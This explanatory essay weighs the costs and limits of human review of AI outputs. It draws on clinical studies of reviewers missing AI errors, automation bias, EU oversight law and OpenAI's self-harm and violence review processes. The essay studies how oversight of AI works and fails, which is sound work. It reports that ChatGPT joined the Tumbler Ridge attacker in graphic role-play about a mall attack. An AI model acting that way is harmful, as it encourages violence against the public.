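Suppose a clinic's assistant drafts answers about medicines, and 1 draft in 2,000 is dangerous. Sending the drafts unchecked costs $50 each on average, discarding them all costs $40, and having a clinician check them costs $32. Checking costs least, so the clinician should read every draft, even when the assistant's confidence is high. The EDPS reports that Britain's health regulator raised concerns in 2018 about Babylon Health's symptom checker, which had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. Delay can make checking the worse choice, though. If a patient describes chest pain, an hour's wait for a clinician could do more harm than a badly worded answer, so the assistant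 should immediately tell the patient to call an ambulance.

In the home address case, a reviewer catches few harmful requests because they can't tell the landlord's tenant from her violent former partner any better than the chatbot can. Paying someone to review these requests adds little, and refusing all of them works better unless harmful ones are very rare. Review becomes worthwhile if the reviewer can check who is asking, for example when a customer requests a copy of their own file and can prove their identity.

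An agent's emails are unusually well suited to a human check because the user knows who should receive them, can review each one in a few seconds, and can't take it back once it is sent. But users pay less attention when the agent asks for approval too often. If *r* drops to 0.1 as a result, the break-even point moves from 1 harmful email in 4,000 to about 1 in 570. It is better for the agent to ask only about emails with attachments or unfamiliar recipients than to ask about every meeting confirmation.

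With ordinary chat, a $2 check costs twenty times what the answer is worth, so no catch rate could justify it. Classifiers and user reports have to provide most of the protection. The $50 loss doesn't apply to every conversation that begins as ordinary chat. If a user starts to talk about suicide, the stakes change and the company has to redo the calculation.

### What European law requires

Two European provisions on human oversight apply even where a check would not otherwise be worth the effort. The first, Article 22 of the GDPR, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, such decisions are lawful only with the person's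 explicit consent, when a contract makes them necessary, or when EU or national law authorises them. Where the basis is consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The insurer cannot avoid Article 22 by having an officer click "approve". EU regulators' 2017 guidelines, as summarised in Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, require the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies. In practice, the line between real and token review is unclear. The EDPS describes how, from 2017, police in Durham, England, used a program to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers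 made the final decision but frequently followed the score, a pattern that some scholars call "quasi-automation".

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to that article. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but negotiations still had to wait for the European Parliament's position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 therefore remains unchanged.

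Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems, so it generally doesn't apply to ordinary chat. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people assigned to oversight to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Two independent reviewers who each caught 60% of errors would together catch 84%, but people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

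These duties were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

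Article 14 covers two of the four conditions, power and information, but not workload or incentives. It requires providers to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of automation bias, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is still no clear standard for effective oversight. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum catch rate, so a company could give a trained reviewer a working stop button without finding out whether *r* is 0.6 or 0.1.

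## How often reviewers catch a model's mistakes

Researchers can estimate *r* by giving reviewers outputs with known errors and counting how many they correct. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington and showed each 18 messages like those patients send through a clinic's website. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it.

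Four of the drafts were seriously wrong. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the child's emergency was missed by 15. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts.

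Between 7 and 9 of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least 4 per draft edited the message but left the error in. A clinic therefore can't treat an edit as proof of careful review.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Asking reviewers whether a system seems safe is no substitute for measuring how many mistakes they catch.

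This was a small simulation. With 20 physicians, a 65% miss rate on one draft is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%, and four errors cannot represent everything a model gets wrong. The patients were fictitious, so nobody would come to harm and the physicians had no memory of them to draw on. Every participant worked from AI drafts, so the results cannot show how often they would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own replies. Errors were also common, appearing in 4 of the 18 drafts.

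### The medical notes that review did improve

A much more encouraging result comes from medical notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write up consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016. The result is therefore about speech recognition and predates the use of language models to draft medical notes.

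Each percentage is the share of notes with at least one error that could plausibly change how someone interprets the note. Professional transcriptionists first corrected the software's text, and then the physician who had dictated the note reviewed and signed it.

| Version of the note | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
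| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91% before the physicians looked at the notes, and the physicians then reduced the remaining errors by about half.

Physicians in the 2016 sample removed about half of the errors that reached them, compared with about a third in Biro's simulation, even though transcriptionists had already removed the easier ones. They may have done better because they had met the patient and knew what they had said. But first-hand knowledge cannot explain most of the overall drop in errors, which came from transcriptionists who had never met the patients. The transcriptionists had a recording to compare with the text, and correcting text was their job. The physicians often signed notes without reading them closely. Transcriptionists leave a conspicuous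 blank for the physician to fill in when a word is inaudible, and Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still had these blanks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant.

Speech software also made different kinds of errors from those a language model makes. It wrote "cereal" for "serial" and turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", errors that a reader can often recognise without knowing the patient. A language model's errors tend to be fluent. O'Kane and colleagues report that omissions account for most errors in AI-generated notes, and these are hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. They also warn that reviewers may check a fluent note containing a serious error less closely than a rough draft.

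An employee of a chatbot company who reads the claim about the landlord has neither first-hand knowledge nor a recording, so the results from Biro's simulation are probably a better guide in that case than the 7.8% figure.

### Automation bias and falling vigilance

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a physician sends the reply about a stomach bug. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a moderator assumes an unflagged conversation is harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers have observed both kinds in settings such as aviation, and that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

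*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a real product, and one that was wrong on 30% of scans might soon lose its users' trust.

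*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were without it. The same review notes that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify.

Reviewers also become less watchful when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened to the physicians in their study, since 14 of the 18 drafts were fine. If they are right, review adds less as models improve. Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 1,000 outputs and an alert reviewer catches 60% of them, stopping 120 and missing 80. A better model makes only 10 errors, but the reviewer, now less watchful, catches 30%, stopping 3 and missing 7. Far fewer errors reach the public with the better model, but the company pays for about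 333 checks for each error stopped, up from about 8.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer may miss an error because they can't tell the flawed output from a good one, or because they suspect a problem but not strongly enough to act. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes that every output seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Flawed outputs seem more wrong on average, but some look fine, and some good outputs look odd.

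Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impression from flawed outputs and the average from good ones, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is how strong the impression has to be before the reviewer intervenes. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width,

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of errors, roughly as Biro's physicians did, and wrongly objects to 5% of good outputs, which is an assumption. Then *d*′ = −0.52 − (−1.64), or about 1.1. Someone who was purely guessing would score 0.

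This reviewer could catch more errors just by objecting more often. At the same sensitivity, the reviewer would catch about 44% of errors with a false alarm rate of 10%, and about 61% with a rate of 20%. Catching 61% without raising more false alarms would require a *d*′ of about 1.9. Telling staff to be stricter mostly moves their threshold for objecting, while giving them access to court records increases their sensitivity.

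The theory also suggests that a low catch rate is not always due to carelessness. Using the symbols from the expected-loss rule, a reviewer who wants to keep total losses down should object only if the impression is at least

[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*B* / *L*)

times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a good one. If errors become ten times rarer, the reviewer needs roughly ten times stronger evidence. With a *d*′ of 1.1, that moves the best threshold by about two standard deviations. If 30% was the best catch rate before, it is now below 1%. The reviewer lets nearly everything through and, given these costs, is right to. Urging such a reviewer to concentrate would achieve little, because the problem is that they cannot tell good outputs from bad ones well enough for the check to be worthwhile.

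An employer that measures only missed errors, or only overall accuracy, can misjudge what is wrong with its reviewers' decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports on 4,551 judgments that language models made as overseers on compliance tasks. Long accounts of how the work had been done led some models to reject correct work, but did not lead the models to miss errors. The models that rejected correct work had become stricter about what they accepted, with no change in their ability to tell correct work from incorrect work. People may react differently, but employers also need to count how often human reviewers reject correct outputs.

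### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If one reviewer catches 30% of errors, two independent reviewers would catch 51% (1 − 0.7²). If either can block an output, they would also wrongly block almost 10% of good outputs.

Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer catches 55% of conspicuous errors and 5% of subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each reviewer still catches 30% on average, but two together catch about 45%. They would catch even fewer if they also had the same training and read the same persuasive draft before forming their own judgments. Each may also be less careful because someone else is checking. A second check can fail badly, as it did when physicians signed the medical notes with blanks still in them, even though the transcriptionist had marked exactly where the physician needed to look.

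A second reviewer is more useful if they have something the first lacks. For the claim about the landlord, someone with access to court records would add more than another reader of the same text.

### Experts doing their own work

Not all researchers find strong automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of people using AI to analyse data and found nine with evidence of the bias and four with little or none. Most of the nine either used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or gave experts a task outside their normal work. The other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. A few studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find the bias, but it was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to check the AI properly.

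This comparison rests on a few studies that also differed in other ways, such as how hard the task was. Biro's physicians and Dratsch's radiologists don't fit the pattern well, because they were experts doing familiar work and still missed most of the errors. However, neither group had real patients, so they had less reason to be careful than in their own clinics.

Evidence from real consultations is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. Software could distinguish the two sets of notes only slightly better than chance, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. But the trial did not measure how many of the chatbot's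 errors they caught, and the notes could have been just as similar if the physicians had ignored the chatbot.

Staff who review flagged conversations for a chatbot company know the company's rules well but usually know nothing about the people involved. They resemble experts in their own clinic when they judge whether an output breaks a rule, but they resemble crowd workers when they judge whether a statement about a stranger is true.

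### Ben Green's case against mandatory oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that laws requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policy documents, mostly proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require that oversight be "meaningful".

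Green first argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. Bans on solely automated decisions invite rubber-stamping. Giving reviewers real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people are poor at judging when to overrule an algorithm. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defines meaningful oversight. The usual recommendations are to explain the algorithm's output and to warn people against relying on it, but explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training.

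Green's second claim, which builds on the first, is that officials who believe a human will catch the errors may adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected. When the system then harms someone, the caseworker who approved its output takes the blame, rather than the people who bought or built it. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk assessment tool called COMPAS when sentencing. The court required a list of warnings about the tool and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a tool that may only support decisions judges would have reached anyway, and that a tool meant to improve decisions has to influence them.

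Green proposes a two-stage process called "institutional oversight" rather than abandoning human oversight or banning algorithms. First, an agency must justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human in charge. Second, the agency must publish the justification, which must pass public review before the agency may use the algorithm.

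Sterz and colleagues respond to the demand for evidence with four conditions that try to identify when oversight can improve outcomes. Baum and Laux respond to a different part of the argument, pointing out that a system can have a human in the loop and still lack oversight. Someone on the loop who monitors the system closely may protect people better than someone who perfunctorily approves each output. They read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring effective oversight of this kind, so the criticism that reviewers rubber-stamp outputs applies more to Article 22.

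The strength of their reply depends on the test for effectiveness. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a checklist drawn from Article 14. A company could satisfy this checklist with reviewers who catch 10% of errors. Green's first stage would be stricter, since the company could not rely on its reviewers until it had shown evidence that they catch enough errors.

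Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge cannot look up. A reviewer with court records can look up a fraud conviction, so Green's pessimism should not carry over completely to factual checks. Green also mentions a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

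The other objection is that the value of review depends on whether the agency would have used the algorithm without it. If so, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors still prevents some harm. But if the agency adopted the algorithm because review was promised, the 70% the reviewer misses are new errors, which may or may not do more damage than the mistakes officials made on their own. Green's argument is therefore strongest for systems that nobody would accept without a human check.

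### What researchers have tried

Employers can also use the planted errors that the EDPS recommends to estimate the catch rate, but a precise estimate requires many errors. If the true rate is 30%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 20 planted errors and 9 points with 100. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used the method on two AI models, checking nearly 10,000 of their reviews against 145 inserted errors. The models found only a small fraction of the errors, but a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found.

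An experiment on machines cannot settle whether planted errors also keep people alert. In theory they should, because a reviewer who meets errors more often has reason to act on weaker suspicions. But the planted errors would have to resemble the real ones, since someone who has learned to look for misspelled medicines may still miss a child's ketoacidosis.

The evidence is better for making people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies ideas from research on people to AI systems that look for security flaws, cites work showing that this reduces over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people use AI more appropriately and decide more accurately when they form their own hypothesis first. But a physician who has to write a full reply before seeing the draft saves no time. A clinic could instead ask for one quick judgment, such as how urgent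 the patient's message is, before showing the draft. That might have helped with the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, though not with the misspelled medicine.

A reviewer's initial judgment is of little use if they don't know enough about the subject. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants recorded their own guesses before questioning a language model, and these were right only 55% of the time. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, still below the model's own 75%. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but these participants did better when the model was wrong, which is when review matters most. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect.

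In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading the model's answer. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The freelancers with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Accepting every answer from the model would have scored 75%. Both groups grew more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models are far stronger, so non-experts would probably find them even harder to correct.

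Despite these results, checking can still be useful. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations from an AI can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when verifying the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If a chatbot links its claim about the landlord to a particular court record, the reviewer can check the record in a minute. If it instead argues persuasively that the claim is likely to be true, it may only make the reviewer more confident.

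Changing the interface has had mixed results. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at a German university for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, and many found the work repetitive. The researchers then made six changes to the software. A filter let the tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the task more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. The study measured the tutors' experience, not how many errors they caught. The tutors remained unsure whether their comments made any difference, which the new interface could not fix because the university used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

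## Human review of conversations about self-harm and violence

When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die or to kill somebody, a reviewer usually sees the conversation too late to change the reply, but can still affect whether anyone else, such as a relative or the police, finds out. The reviewer has to guess what a stranger will do next, whereas the transcriptionists who corrected medical notes had a recording to check against.

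At OpenAI, classifiers and other automated systems flag a message or a pattern of behaviour, then a trained reviewer reads it in context. If the case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria, according to OpenAI. When users threaten others, the company can ban them and tell the police. It doesn't report users to the police for being at risk of suicide, according to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. For those users, it has built a way to notify people who know them.

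### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that the company began rolling out in May 2026. An adult user can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact directly and suggests how to begin.

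A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. If they decide the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short email, text message or in-app notice. The message gives the general reason it was sent, includes a request to check in with the user, and links to advice on how to do so. It contains no chat details or transcripts. The user can remove the contact at any time, and contacts can remove themselves.

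The reviewer is a gate for the notice in Baum and Laux's sense, since it goes out only if the reviewer approves it. The user hears about the possible notice before the reviewer decides. This gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first, but some users will also learn about flags that a reviewer then dismisses.

OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. This target doesn't cover delays before the classifier flags the conversation. It may be hard to meet, since the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

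A mistaken notice does little harm if it only leads a friend the user chose to make an unnecessary phone call, so reviewers can reasonably send notices on weaker evidence than they would need to contact the police. The larger weakness is that the feature protects only people who have nominated someone, and a very isolated user may have nobody to nominate.

### Parental alerts

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can receive similar alerts. A person also reviews these before they are sent, at least when they concern self-harm. When OpenAI introduced the alerts in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), it said that a small trained team would review possible cases. It accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm and thought this better than staying silent, which implies a low threshold for alerting parents.

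The company has since added alerts about disordered eating, which trained reviewers also check before parents receive them. Alerts about violence "may follow a different review process", according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, so a parent cannot assume that a person has approved one.

| Who finds out | Reason | Does a person decide first? | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
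| An adult's trusted contact | Serious concern about self-harm | Yes | General reason and advice |
| A linked parent | Serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating | Yes | Type of concern and sources of help |
| A linked parent | ChatGPT ends a chat, or OpenAI suspends or closes the account, over violence | Not necessarily | Type of concern and action taken |
| Police | Imminent and credible risk to others | Yes | Messages from the conversation |

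### An outside test of the alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026, tested whether parental alerts arrive. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online. Its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

Testers created more than a dozen free accounts, registered them to teenagers and linked each one to a parent account before the first message. They then played four characters. One was a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life, and another was a 13-year-old who wanted to injure herself more seriously. The other two, aged 17 and 16, had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert, although every one contained explicit disclosures.

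The institute did receive four alerts during its wider testing, all on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Testers entered 990 prompts on one account, which was registered to a 13-year-old. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these prompts warranted a crisis resource such as a hotline. The account produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and one three days after. A second account, with 251 such prompts out of 450, also produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. No alert gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, and the institute received no repeat alerts as the conversations continued.

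The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. Its results also fit a simpler explanation, that an account with hundreds of crisis messages has hundreds of chances to trigger an alert. If every such message had a 2 in 541 chance of triggering one, a new account with 20 crisis messages would produce an alert only about 7% of the time. The accounts also differed in that the ones that produced alerts were paid and the new ones were free. Either way, a parent could not rely on hearing about a teenager's first disclosure.

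OpenAI told NPR that the testers hadn't waited long enough, because the link between two accounts takes several hours to activate (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). It told the institute that activation takes about three hours. The institute checked its records and found that it had linked some of the accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. Its director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that "several" accounts past the activation period had still produced no alerts.

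OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the test but does not invalidate it. If five accounts remained, for example, a true alert rate as high as 45% could still produce no alerts from any of them. The delay is also a problem in itself. OpenAI added it to its help page only after the institute's test, and a parent who links the accounts because they are worried one night may get no alerts until the next day.

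### A missed flag or a reviewer's decision

Suppose the parent's phone stays silent. The classifier may have missed the conversation, or a reviewer may have read it and decided against an alert. The case may also be waiting in a queue. Testers can't distinguish these causes because they see only whether an alert arrives. If the classifier flags a share *c* of real crises and reviewers pass on a share *v* of those, then

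alert rate = *c* × *v*.

If 10% of crises lead to an alert, it could be that the classifier flags every crisis and reviewers send alerts for one in ten, or that the classifier flags only one in ten and reviewers send alerts for all of those. OpenAI should look at its reviewers' instructions and workload in the first case and retrain the classifier in the second.

A reviewer might also have a good reason not to send an alert. The 14-year-old in the test has an abusive father, and she says he will kill her if ChatGPT contacts him. Alerting him could put her in more danger, but not alerting him would count as a failure in the test. Adults can avoid this problem by choosing their own trusted contact.

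OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many conversations its systems flag, how many its reviewers pass on, and how long each step takes. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists the speed of alerts and the number of missed alerts among the things outsiders don't know. Testers could learn more from Trusted Contact, because ChatGPT tells the user when the system has flagged the conversation. If that message appears but the contact receives no notice, the classifier worked and the cause is in a later step.

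Until a reviewer acts, the teenager has only the chatbot's replies. Before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026, the institute ran 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. The share of replies that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, but the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. She also wounded 27 people. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

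*Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in December 2024 she told ChatGPT she wanted to carry out a "historical shooting", and that by May 2025 it was joining her in graphic role-play about an attack on a shopping mall. OpenAI's automated system detected the account late, in June 2025, and sent it to human review. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to the Canadian government.

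Staff had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They decided that she had broken the rules, and the company closed the account. The *Wall Street Journal* later revealed that some employees had wanted to report her. Their concern shows that some people inside the company recognised a danger, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how reliable such concern is without knowing how often employees urge a report about someone who then does nothing.

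OpenAI decided not to refer the account because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold at the time. The attack was still eight months away, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under its revised criteria, in effect admitting that the old threshold was too high for this case.

Follow-up failed more plainly. After the ban she used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. The company discovered it only after her name became public. Several months before the attack she told ChatGPT that she owned semiautomatic rifles, and the timing suggests she was using the second account. If OpenAI had connected the accounts, a reviewer could have read about the rifles alongside the conversations that led to the ban.

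It is uncertain whether a referral to police would have prevented the attack. Harrison Dupré reports that police had already visited the family several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily confiscated its guns. A report from OpenAI might have prompted another visit, or officers might have thought it added little to what they knew. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had encouraged the attacker more than 500 times to seek outside help, but this did not prevent the attack.

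### What OpenAI changed

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary said OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user may now qualify for referral without naming a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

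Some of these changes were already several months old, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when it had made them. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before the attack, rechecking the accounts it had already banned might have led it to refer this one in time.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to recheck previously flagged ChatGPT messages under its new safety standards. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that he expected the company to do this, but that OpenAI did not specifically confirm it. Solomon later said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him the work was under way, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the company's new protocols.

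In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager for violent activity. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. It also disclosed making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by then, so OpenAI made roughly one referral for every five million users.

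Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing those numbers. Readers therefore cannot tell from the Q3 figure whether the company is reporting more people than before, or whether it is reporting the right people.

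OpenAI's new rules remain largely voluntary. American law lets a company disclose a user's messages in an emergency but sets no specific safety standards for when it should, according to Huxiu. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over its failure to warn police. The province's attorney general also asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, warns that restricting who can use chatbots would not settle what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

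### When to tell the police

A lower threshold would let police use information that OpenAI doesn't have. In spring 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun. After the conversation was flagged and a person reviewed it, OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the messages to the local sheriff. Detectives compared them with threatening texts that the woman had saved, and they arrested him in May.

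IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written death threats and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation. 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that his lawyer said he owned no guns, although he had told ChatGPT that he had bought several. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but he was already harassing her, so the report to police helped her even if the murder plan was a fantasy.

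Brazilian authorities arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI told the FBI about conversations in which he had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only one side of the conversation. This gap is serious because a violent message may read differently if the chatbot had just proposed the scene.

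The expected-loss rule can show what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the chance that a user will attack someone, *s* the chance that a report prevents the attack, *L* the harm from the attack and *W* the harm from reporting somebody who would have done nothing. A report is worthwhile when

*qsL* > (1 − *q*)*W*.

Suppose preventing one attack is worth 100 mistaken reports, so that *L* = 100*W*. If police always prevented the attack, OpenAI should report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of committing one. If police succeeded one time in five, the cutoff would rise to about 5%. Both cutoffs are far lower than "imminent and credible" suggests, which supports a lower threshold.

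It is hard to identify people whose risk is even that high, because reviewers have to tell the few who will act from the many who write violent fiction or vent after a breakup. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users are planning an attack, and a review process catches 80% of them and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of the others. It would report 800 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be right. For 5% to be right, it could wrongly report only about one harmless user in 60,000.

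How much a person uses a chatbot may also be a poor guide to their risk of violence. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's use of ChatGPT dropped sharply in late 2025, a few months before the attack.

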